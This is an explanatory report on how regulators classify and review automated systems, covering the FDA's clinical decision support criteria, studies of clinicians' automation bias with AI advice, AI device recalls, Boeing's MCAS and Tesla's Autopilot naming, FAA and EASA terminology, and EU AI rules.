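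Congress created this rule in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The FDA issued draft guidance on it in 2017 and 2019, final guidance in 2022 and a revision on 6 January 2026 (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the FDA). The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), is dated 29 January and makes a minor correction to that revision. It gives the FDA's interpretation of the law and does not bind developers, who may argue for a different interpretation.

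### The four criteria

The criterion on inputs rules out software that analyses a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body. The FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern, so a program may use one glucose result from a patient's record, but not a continuous monitor's readings every 30 minutes. The agency accepts that single results and patterns lie on a continuum, and it gives examples instead of a cut-off.

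To meet the criterion on information, the software must use medical information about the patient or general medical information, such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. The FDA wants the relevance of patient information to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", so software that uses genetic variants with no established link to the diagnosis would fail this criterion.

Under the criterion on recommendations, the software must support a health care professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients or their carers remains a device. The FDA also holds that the software must not replace or direct the professional's judgment. A list of options, ranked or not, meets this criterion, but a single specific diagnosis or treatment does not.

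Finally, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected data. The agency expects this however complex the software is, and even if it is proprietary.

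Severity of harm matters much less here than in aviation. Software that meets the legal criteria for the highest-risk class of devices cannot be exempt, and the health secretary can bring a function back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Otherwise, exemption depends on the four criteria. In the FDA's examples, a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs can be exempt, while one that diagnoses sinus infections from the sound of a cough is a device. A wrong cancer drug could do far more harm than a wrong diagnosis of sinusitis, so the exemption relies heavily on the oncologist actually checking the ranking. The US military's matrix would still require safety analysis of the chemotherapy program.

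### What changed in January 2026

In 2022, the FDA required software to offer a list of options. According to the law firm Covington, this was hard to apply because developers seemed to need a list even when only one option was clinically appropriate. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation in that situation, if the software meets the other criteria. It still considers that such software fails the criterion on recommendations. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an article from the law firm Cooley, overstates the change by treating this software as outside the legal definition of a device. The FDA could reverse this policy without action by Congress.

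Covington also notes that the FDA has not explained how developers should decide when only one option is appropriate. Doctors often want the software to work that out for them. If a program recommends one antibiotic when another would also be appropriate, its advice is incomplete and it no longer qualifies for the FDA's leniency, but the doctor may not notice either problem.

The FDA also changed its reason for excluding software that supports time-critical decisions. In 2022, it excluded this software under the criterion on recommendations. It now does so under the criterion on independent review, because a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the advice. The correction of 29 January removed leftover references to the old position. The change has little practical effect, but the new reasoning is better because urgency affects whether a clinician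 can check the software's advice, not whether that advice counts as a recommendation. The agency still has not defined "time-critical".

The FDA considers the level of automation under the same criterion because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no advice came. It treats a sepsis alarm as a device partly because the alarm supports an urgent decision. A nurse who has learned to wait for the alarm may also miss a patient with sepsis if it doesn't sound.

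Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single paper from 2004. Newer evidence supports at least part of that concern. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, participants relied more on AI under time pressure, and more experienced participants relied on it less. Less reliance is not always better, since experienced doctors may also ignore good advice.

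### Three products

Suppose a program helps a doctor choose the dose of an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. It estimates kidney function in men with a standard formula:

(140 − age) × weight in kilograms / (72 × creatinine in milligrams per decilitre)

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. For a 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kilograms and has a creatinine level of 2 milligrams per decilitre, the program estimates kidney function at 35 millilitres per minute. If the drug's label tells doctors to halve the dose when the result is below 50, the program displays the calculation, the label and the halved dose, so the doctor can check the recommendation with a pocket calculator. The program gives only one recommendation, but the FDA would probably not require review because the label allows only one dose.

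However, software isn't exempt just because its rules are simple. The FDA classifies a calculator for mealtime insulin doses as a device because its users are diabetic patients, and they need the answer immediately.

A language model that cites its sources is harder to classify. Suppose a psychiatrist gives it the notes of a patient with depression, and it returns a ranked list of treatments with a citation for each. The inputs are text, the user is a professional and nothing is urgent, so the model's status depends on whether the psychiatrist can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA describes a similar tool that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. That tool is a device because it does not supply the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. Citations alone would therefore not be enough to exempt the language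 model.

The chemotherapy program passes because its maker explains how it selected the studies, supplies the full reports, summarises the strength of each study and gives the basis for the ranking. A language model can link to reports, but its developer may be unable to explain why it chose those studies or ranked one drug above another. The developer could avoid this problem by limiting the model to a fixed library and ranking the drugs by a published rule, so that the model only puts the result into words. It would be harder for a general chatbot to pass, because people could use it in emergencies or ask it to draw on unreliable sources. Covington notes that the FDA has not directly addressed how medical chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria.

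The third product converts a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of returning to hospital within 90 days, without showing which facts it used. The FDA's closest example is a program that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports its overall performance. The program is still a device because the doctor cannot see which information it considers, whether the training and validation data were independent and resemble the doctor's own patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The readmission score would be a device for the same reasons.

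Its maker might be able to correct this without making the mechanism readable, by publishing the inputs, the data and the validation results for different groups of patients, and by showing the main variables behind each score. The FDA does not require the doctor to be able to recompute the number. A neural network could therefore pass in principle, though even a hand-written score would fail if its formula were secret.

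Several of the FDA's examples start with software that the agency would not review and then change one feature, which shows what its decision depends on.

| Software the FDA would leave alone | Changed version that is a device | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates future heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Estimates the risk for the next 24 hours | Time to check |
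| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Inputs |
| Drafts a summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Also reads the scan | Inputs |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does so for acute pain after an injury | Time to check |

Any program in the table could be AI or ordinary software. The FDA lists AI with expert panels and statistical modelling as methods that a maker might describe to users, and does not treat it as a reason for or against exemption.

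### Does a generated explanation count?

A language model can write a fluent explanation for any recommendation, so a maker might argue that its product always lets the clinician review the basis for its advice. The argument works for some explanations. Suppose a program advises against a drug because the patient has asthma and the drug's label warns against using it in patients with asthma. The clinician can confirm both facts, so it doesn't matter how the program composed the explanation.

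The clinician's check fails when the explanation is only a plausible story. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, used one model to diagnose skin conditions from photographs and a separate language model to write reasons for each diagnosis. The language model had not made the diagnosis, so it could only supply arguments for a conclusion already reached. When the first model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the language model wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a recognised sign of melanoma. A reader without medical training would have found this convincing.

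An accurate explanation can also leave out a crucial fact. If the software recommends penicillin and correctly explains why the infection calls for it, the doctor may not realise that the software never read the patient's allergy record. This is why the FDA asks makers to identify inputs and missing data. It also wants clinicians to see the results of validation studies, which an explanation of one patient's case cannot provide. A generated explanation therefore helps to meet the criterion when it leads the clinician to facts they can check, but it is not enough by itself.

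Well before the Cures Act, the FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (1998) similarly advised that expert systems, which apply rules drawn from human specialists, should show the reasoning path behind each conclusion so that users could judge whether it was sound. The guidance described neural networks as "difficult (if not impossible)" to qualify by traditional software engineering methods.

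The FDA responded by asking for other evidence. It asked developers to justify the design of the network and its training data, explain how they had avoided overtraining, and test the finished network on further data. It also asked them to check that the network had not learned some peculiarity of the training set, such as a mark that one hospital puts on its scans, and to show users the raw data next to the output. As with other software, the depth of the FDA's review depended on how badly the network could injure someone. Like aviation authorities today, the agency changed how developers could show safety without lowering the level of safety it required.

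### Can clinicians catch the errors?

The exemption assumes that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. A 2023 *JAMA* study by Jabbour and colleagues gave early reason to doubt this. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw the patients' X-rays and a model's ratings, and half also received explanations.

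AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they used a systematically biased model, and to 63.9% when the biased model also gave explanations. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) puts the loss with explanations at 9.1 percentage points, which implies that the clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. The explanations therefore recovered little, if any, of the lost accuracy.

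Experience gives clinicians only limited protection against wrong advice from software. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI system had rated a set of mammograms. The first ten ratings were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. Because the "AI" was simulated and its error rate was high, these figures show how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, but they do not predict accuracy in a hospital.

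Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered to half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those offered error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

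If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Part of that gap may come from the help the comparison group got from correct advice, so the trial cannot establish how much worse the other doctors did with the errors than they would have done with no advice.

### Lists and step-by-step reasoning

The format of the advice also matters, and the evidence gives some reason to doubt the FDA's preference for lists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4 as a diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

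Seeing the AI's step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI, while seeing a list of five possible diagnoses did not clearly improve it. When the list's top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis 80% of the time. They repeated a wrong diagnosis that came with little or no explanation 25% to 31% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete. The percentages are uncertain because the model's main answer was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and these were not always the same cases. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a list protects a clinician's judgment better than a single recommendation.

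Spitzer and colleagues say step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the lists. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, much the same as when they had little or no explanation. Flawed reasoning also did not make them less likely to follow a correct diagnosis, which they did slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94%) than when it was right (91%). Some of the benefit probably arose because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it did not (75%). In cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

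The results can also be roughly compared with the requirements for runtime monitors. In 100 cases with step-by-step reasoning, the model would give 20 wrong diagnoses, and the radiologists would follow about six of them. They would also reject five to seven of the 80 correct ones. They would therefore miss about three in ten of the model's errors, whereas a monitor for a landing system may have to miss fewer than one in 10,000. The radiologists might have made some of those six mistakes without the model. Rejecting more diagnoses would not always help patients, since the model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

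In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), language models helped less experienced doctors, but biased answers sharply reduced the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

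### Who checks, and when

The evidence supports the FDA's distinction between professionals and patients. Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma from harmless moles. A correct prediction from the model raised their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, or by 13.4 if it came with a written explanation. A wrong prediction lowered it by 14.6 points, or by 21.1 with an explanation. The explanations helped on balance because the model was right in 10 of 12 cases. If people responded the same way to a less accurate model, explanations would lower their accuracy overall once the model was right less than about 58% of the time.

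Wrong predictions barely changed the accuracy of the 153 primary care physicians in the same study. This is weak evidence that they could recognise bad advice, because they had little accuracy to lose. Their task was much harder because they had to name the disease themselves, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time.

When physicians saw the model's answer and written explanation before forming their own opinion, the share who were right only when the model was right rose by 19 percentage points. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the researchers had not expected so clear an effect in experienced clinicians. They recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the software's. The FDA's criteria do not cover the order in which clinicians see the advice, although it may affect independent judgment as much as the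 content of the explanation.

Warnings can help doctors using AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. They did better because the warnings showed them where to look, which is different from finding the error by reviewing the basis for the advice. The traffic light would also fail if all the models made the same mistake.

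Most of these experiments used written cases with no real patient, and several used deliberately high error rates, so clinicians may behave differently at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot's help. This suggests that the doctors who had its help were not copying its assessments, but it does not show that they would have caught an error, because the researchers did not test them with wrong advice.

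The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their product allows independent review. For example, a developer could give 100 clinicians ten cases each, plant a realistic error in two of each clinician's cases, and count how many of the 200 errors the clinicians reject. A comparison group would show how many mistakes clinicians make without the software. This test would provide much better evidence than a well-written label, and it would work for either a dosing rule or a neural network.

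### What happened to the AI devices that the FDA reviewed

The FDA regulates software that fails any of the criteria as a device, unless it chooses not to. For most AI devices, review means 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make the product less safe or effective. The earlier device need not contain AI, so a maker can compare a neural network that measures the heart with a program in which a technician traces the heart's outline by hand.

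Clearing a device based on its equivalence to an earlier one saves repeated work, but small losses in performance can add up. If each new device's detection rate were two percentage points lower than the last, and reviewers accepted each difference as minor, the fifth successor to a device that found 95% of tumours would find only 85%. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing on people.

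One study matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls, and 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. Devices whose makers reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls.

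Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Makers recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference. Ren and colleagues describe missing evidence as associated with a higher chance of recall, which is a stronger claim than such a wide range supports.

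The studies seem to disagree about how soon problems appear because they measure different things. Lee and colleagues count every recall, so a device with ten early recalls adds ten to the total. Ren and colleagues measure how long each recalled device lasted before its recall.

Neither study by itself compares AI-enabled devices with other devices. Lee and colleagues write that the share of recalls within a year was about double the rate for all 510(k) devices, but the rate for all devices comes from someone else's study, which covered 2008 to 2017. The two groups differ in period and product mix, so AI may not be the reason for the gap. Some recalls of AI-enabled devices also have little to do with AI. Lee and colleagues counted 14 for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical ones.

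A low recall rate does not prove safety either, because a maker can recall a product only after someone notices a fault, and no one may notice for years that a diagnostic program misses one cancer in 50. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so they may have missed faults that those updates fixed.

These records cannot show whether the exemption for software that clinicians can check is safe, because they cover only devices. Makers of exempt software do not need clearance and, unlike device makers, do not have to report malfunctions to the FDA. Neither study would have counted an exempt program that ranked chemotherapy drugs wrongly for a year.

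## What happens when a name or category understates what a system does?

A medical program that meets the FDA's four criteria falls into a category that is exempt from review. Categories also affect how closely authorities examine parts of aircraft and cars, and makers have some freedom in how they describe their products. Boeing used that freedom in describing a 737 MAX flight control function that contained no AI, and carmakers use it when they class a system that steers and brakes as driver assistance.

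### What MCAS did

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the new engines tended to push the nose up further, which could lead to a stall. In a steep test turn, pilots also felt the control column slacken where the rules require a smooth force. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

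Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

This happened on three flights, two of which crashed. The first was a Lion Air flight with a replacement sensor misaligned by about 21 degrees. Its crew eventually cut off electric control of the stabilizer, adjusted it by hand and landed safely. On 29 October 2018, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed after one sensor read 59 degrees higher than the other, killing 157 people.

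### An addition to speed trim

The 737 already had a function called speed trim, which, like MCAS, moves the stabilizer automatically. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, describes how Boeing employees decided to present MCAS as part of speed trim.

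Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. A May 2013 entry in the company's tracking database read, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", and suggested calling the function "revised speed trim" instead of MCAS. According to an email summarising the discussion, emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". The team decided to keep using the name inside Boeing but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf agreed.

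Boeing denies hiding anything. It told the House committee that its staff had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, by name and as a "new" system, and that the 2013 team had chosen to keep the name. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, some of which called it new, and that MCAS was technically part of speed trim. It objects to what Boeing emphasized, and the emails support that objection because they show employees considering cost and scrutiny when they discussed how to describe MCAS.

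The description classified the software correctly but gave little information about what it could do. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than speed trim did. Pulling back on the control column of a 737 normally interrupts any electric command that pushes the nose down, but MCAS disabled this familiar protection, so pulling back did not interrupt MCAS.

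Boeing had used a function of the same name on a military refuelling tanker, and the House committee compared the two.

| | Tanker | 737 MAX as first delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One at a time |
| Repeated action | Moved the stabilizer once per activation | Could act again and again while the reading stayed high |
| Strength | Limited, so that pilots could counter it easily | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement each time |
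| How pilots could disable it | Pull back on the column | Follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer |

Neither the name "MCAS" nor the phrase "addition to speed trim" would have revealed any of these differences to a reviewer.

### How Boeing graded the hazard

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure condition, two classes below catastrophic. KNKT explains that Boeing had to trace the effects of each part's failure through the system only for the two most severe classes, and that this analysis could have exposed MCAS's reliance on one sensor. The rating also meant that Boeing did not have to use a second sensor. Boeing had calculated that losing one sensor while the other gave a false reading was beyond extremely improbable, but a false reading alone could activate MCAS.

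The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the movement, counter it with the control column within three seconds, and then trim the aircraft to remove the force. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report from the US accident investigation board, describes how Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would and watching pilots respond. Boeing did not simulate a failed sensor, so the pilots got none of the alarms that such a failure would set off. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall while other alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB called this a gap between the assumptions behind certification and the experience of real crews.

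In Boeing's defence, its assumptions followed FAA guidance, and it used them for all its models. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities that examined the certification, found no studies to support the reaction times in that guidance.

Boeing also had evidence against the assumption that trained pilots would always react in time. In 2012, two of its test pilots faced a runaway stabilizer during a steep turn in a simulator. One, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should rate the failure as catastrophic, since some pilots might not recognise it quickly enough. According to the House committee, Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and could find no record of having sent any of them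 to the FAA. The test casts doubt on the assumption, though two pilots in an unusual manoeuvre are a poor guide to how most crews would react.

### The function grew

In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabilizer in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The programme's leaders approved the change on the morning of 30 March. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did.

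Investigators disagree about how Boeing reassessed the hazard. The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the revised function in a simulator and the hazard rating stayed the same, but KNKT found that the simulator tests never let the stabilizer reach the full 2.5 degrees. On either account, Boeing did not test the larger movement together with repeated activations and the alarms from a failed sensor. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation.

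The written safety assessment was also out of date. According to the Indonesian report, as quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design certification* (2019), the new limit allowed much more movement "than was specified in the original safety assessment document". KNKT adds that the FAA's flight control specialists may therefore not have known about the change. Boeing says that it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff saw the expanded function during test flights. Both accounts may be true, because someone who watches a function work in flight does not necessarily learn that the written safety analysis is out of date.

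### The review that MCAS missed

The certification of the MAX produced 88 issue papers, which the FAA uses to address novel questions, but none was specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the FAA would probably have required one if FAA technical staff had fully understood MCAS, because Boeing was using the stabilizer in a new way. The panel also thought an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the control surface that pilots move with the column.

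The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving the stabilizer's safety assessment, which covered MCAS. In December 2016, it delegated that approval to Boeing employees authorised to act for it. Few people could see the whole function because information about MCAS was spread across separate groups within the agency.

It is uncertain how much the name contributed to this. Boeing's pilots were already assessing the hazard in 2012, before the discussion about what to call MCAS, and the rating was based on assumptions about pilots that had nothing to do with speed trim. The name probably did its harm later, by making people outside Boeing less likely to question the rating. It also kept pilots from learning about MCAS, and KNKT believes that knowing about it would have improved their chances. Poor maintenance, a badly calibrated sensor and the crew's difficulty with checklists also contributed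 to the Lion Air crash. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue to resolve before the aircraft could return to service. A reviewer could have found that problem without knowing what Boeing called the function.

### A category that depends on intent

The car industry classifies driving automation using the SAE J3016 standard, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation that can drive anywhere a person could). The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes. A Level 3 system does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver has to take over only when the system signals.

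A driving system's automation level depends on what the maker designed it to do and what role it gives the driver, so no road test can measure it. Suppose two companies sell cars with identical cameras, computers and software. One tells drivers to watch the road at all times, so its system is Level 2. The other says its system can handle motorway driving alone and will give drivers enough warning to take over, so it claims Level 3. On the same motorway, the two cars would steer and brake in the same way.

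Rules for automated driving generally apply from Level 3. In California, for instance, a company needs a permit to test or deploy autonomous vehicles on public roads, but not to sell a car with Level 2 assistance. The second company in the example would therefore have to satisfy the authority before its customers could use the system, while the first would not.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, but only if drivers do supervise. An attentive driver can deal with a fallen ladder or confusing roadworks, so the system does not have to cope with everything. A regulator that moved a system to a higher level because it drove well would also penalise a company for improving its product while still telling drivers to supervise it. But if many drivers read their phones instead, the car is in practice driving itself under rules written for assistance, and its level does not change.

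The word "assistance" also covers more in cars than the FAA's corresponding term, "assistive", does in aircraft. In the FAA's categories, a system that steers and brakes while the driver monitors it would count as supervised automation, not assistive. The word "supervised" draws attention to the monitoring on which safety depends.

### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

From May 2021, Tesla marketed its driver assistance as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and said the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". These names overstated to customers what the system could do, although its category, driver assistance, may understate it to regulators. The statement about trips is especially hard to reconcile with a Level 2 classification based on design intent, because it describes an intention to build something well above that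 level.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced on 16 December that the department had adopted the findings but reduced the penalties. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

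Tesla argued that the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), an article highly critical of the company. The department's long delay is hard to excuse if the names were dangerous, but it doesn't make them any clearer to car buyers. The judge wrote that the names followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". "Autopilot" is the easier name to defend, since an aircraft's autopilot also works under a pilot's supervision. But airline pilots are trained to monitor one, unlike most car buyers.

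The case ended without a suspension. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reported on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California, and the Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) described the same outcome.

The DMV's remedy corrected the advertising but left the system in the same category. The department had objected that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, so it had no reason to apply the rules for such vehicles to them. The new description is more accurate, and buyers can tell from the word "supervised" that they have to monitor the car. The change of name does not establish whether drivers actually do so.

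### Assistants and teammates

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA tells developers to treat AI in aircraft "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". In its 2025 framework, the agency advises against describing it with words such as "assistant" and "teaming".

When automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for that task moves from the pilot to the system's designer. If the maker calls the system a teammate, people may think some of the responsibility has passed to the software, which cannot be accountable. The FAA therefore holds that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot.

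The other reason is that a human name gives pilots the wrong idea of how the system will fail. A human copilot who loses sight of the runway will usually say so, but a neural network that mistakes a taxiway for a runway may keep reporting its position with no sign of a problem. A pilot who thinks of the network as a colleague may therefore wait for a warning it won't give. The FAA supports this with its experience of complex automation but gives no measurements of how much the wording matters, so the rule is best regarded as a precaution that takes little effort.

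EASA, by contrast, calls the middle level of its AI classification "human-AI teaming". At that level, a person and a system share a task, and in the more advanced form they may adjust the division of work as they go. EASA separates these systems because they raise questions that ordinary automation does not. The name identifies products whose developers must provide extra evidence, for example that the pilot and the system have the same understanding of the situation and that each can tell what the other is doing.

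The two positions can be reconciled fairly easily, because EASA could ask for the same evidence under a name such as "shared control", and the FAA would still need evidence about shared tasks whatever it called them. The FAA's term "assistive" is close to "assistant", but it describes what a function does without suggesting a person. The FAA's wording is better, because pilots and salespeople will repeat a category's name without EASA's definition.

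### Checks that do not rely on the name

The MCAS and Tesla cases are well documented because they went wrong. Boeing and others gave the House committee about 600,000 pages of records, and nobody collects such records about functions that work. Manufacturers often add to existing systems, and many additions may deserve the light review they get. Two cases cannot show how often a modest description hides a serious hazard. To find out, a regulator could take a random sample of functions that makers described as extensions, have independent engineers grade them without seeing the description, and count how often the new grade was higher than the original. Until then, the two cases are most useful for identifying checks that would have caught these errors at a reasonable cost.

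One check is to classify a function by the worst effect it could credibly have. For MCAS, engineers would have assumed a false reading from one sensor and no help from the pilots, which leads to a dive. They could then have lowered the rating only if simulator tests, with all the alarms sounding, showed that ordinary crews would recover. If half the pilots took more than ten seconds, the rating would have stayed high, and Boeing would have needed a second sensor. The check has to allow for help from pilots where the evidence supports it. Otherwise almost every flight control would need the strictest assurance, including many whose failures crews handle easily.

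Another check is to reclassify a function whenever its control authority changes. The trigger should be a physical change in how far, how fast or how often the output can move something, in what conditions, or who can stop it. The 2016 redesign of MCAS changed at least two of these. Boeing reassessed MCAS in some form and kept the same rating, so a second look by the same team is not enough. The maker should return to the original list of failures, update the safety assessment, and send both to the people who approved the earlier version. The same rule could apply to a software update that extends a car's assistance from motorways to city streets.

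Regulators can also compare a system's stated use with its actual use. The Lion Air crash gave Boeing and the FAA strong evidence that crews did not respond to MCAS as the safety assessment had assumed. Three months later, Boeing still defended its reasons for leaving MCAS out of pilot training, and the second crash followed within six weeks.

For driver assistance, the comparison needs data on attention as well as crashes. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 kilometres and drivers fail to correct 1% of these mistakes, so that an uncorrected mistake occurs every 100,000 kilometres. The maker then improves the software so that it makes dangerous mistakes a tenth as often, but drivers come to trust it and miss half of them. Uncorrected mistakes now occur every 20,000 kilometres, five times as often as before. A regulator that looked only at the software would see an improvement,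 and the system's category would not have changed. The regulator could instead require the maker to measure how often drivers miss mistakes, and set a limit above which the system must either hold drivers' attention better or meet the requirements for driving without them.

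## Do laws about AI raise, lower or waive safety requirements?

Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to write rules specifically for AI, so whether a product counts as AI may change what its maker has to prove. Some of these rules add requirements and others relax them.

| Law | What triggers it | Effect on safety requirements | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A legal definition of AI, combined with a safety role in a regulated product | Adds requirements | The product must already need assessment by an outside body |
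| EU Machinery Regulation | A safety function that depends on machine learning | Makes assessment by an outside body compulsory | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm from a defective product, including software | Leaves approval unchanged but makes the maker liable | The same for AI and other software |
| SANDBOX Act, a bill in the US Senate | An AI product or service | Would waive or modify federal rules | An application, safeguards and a time limit |
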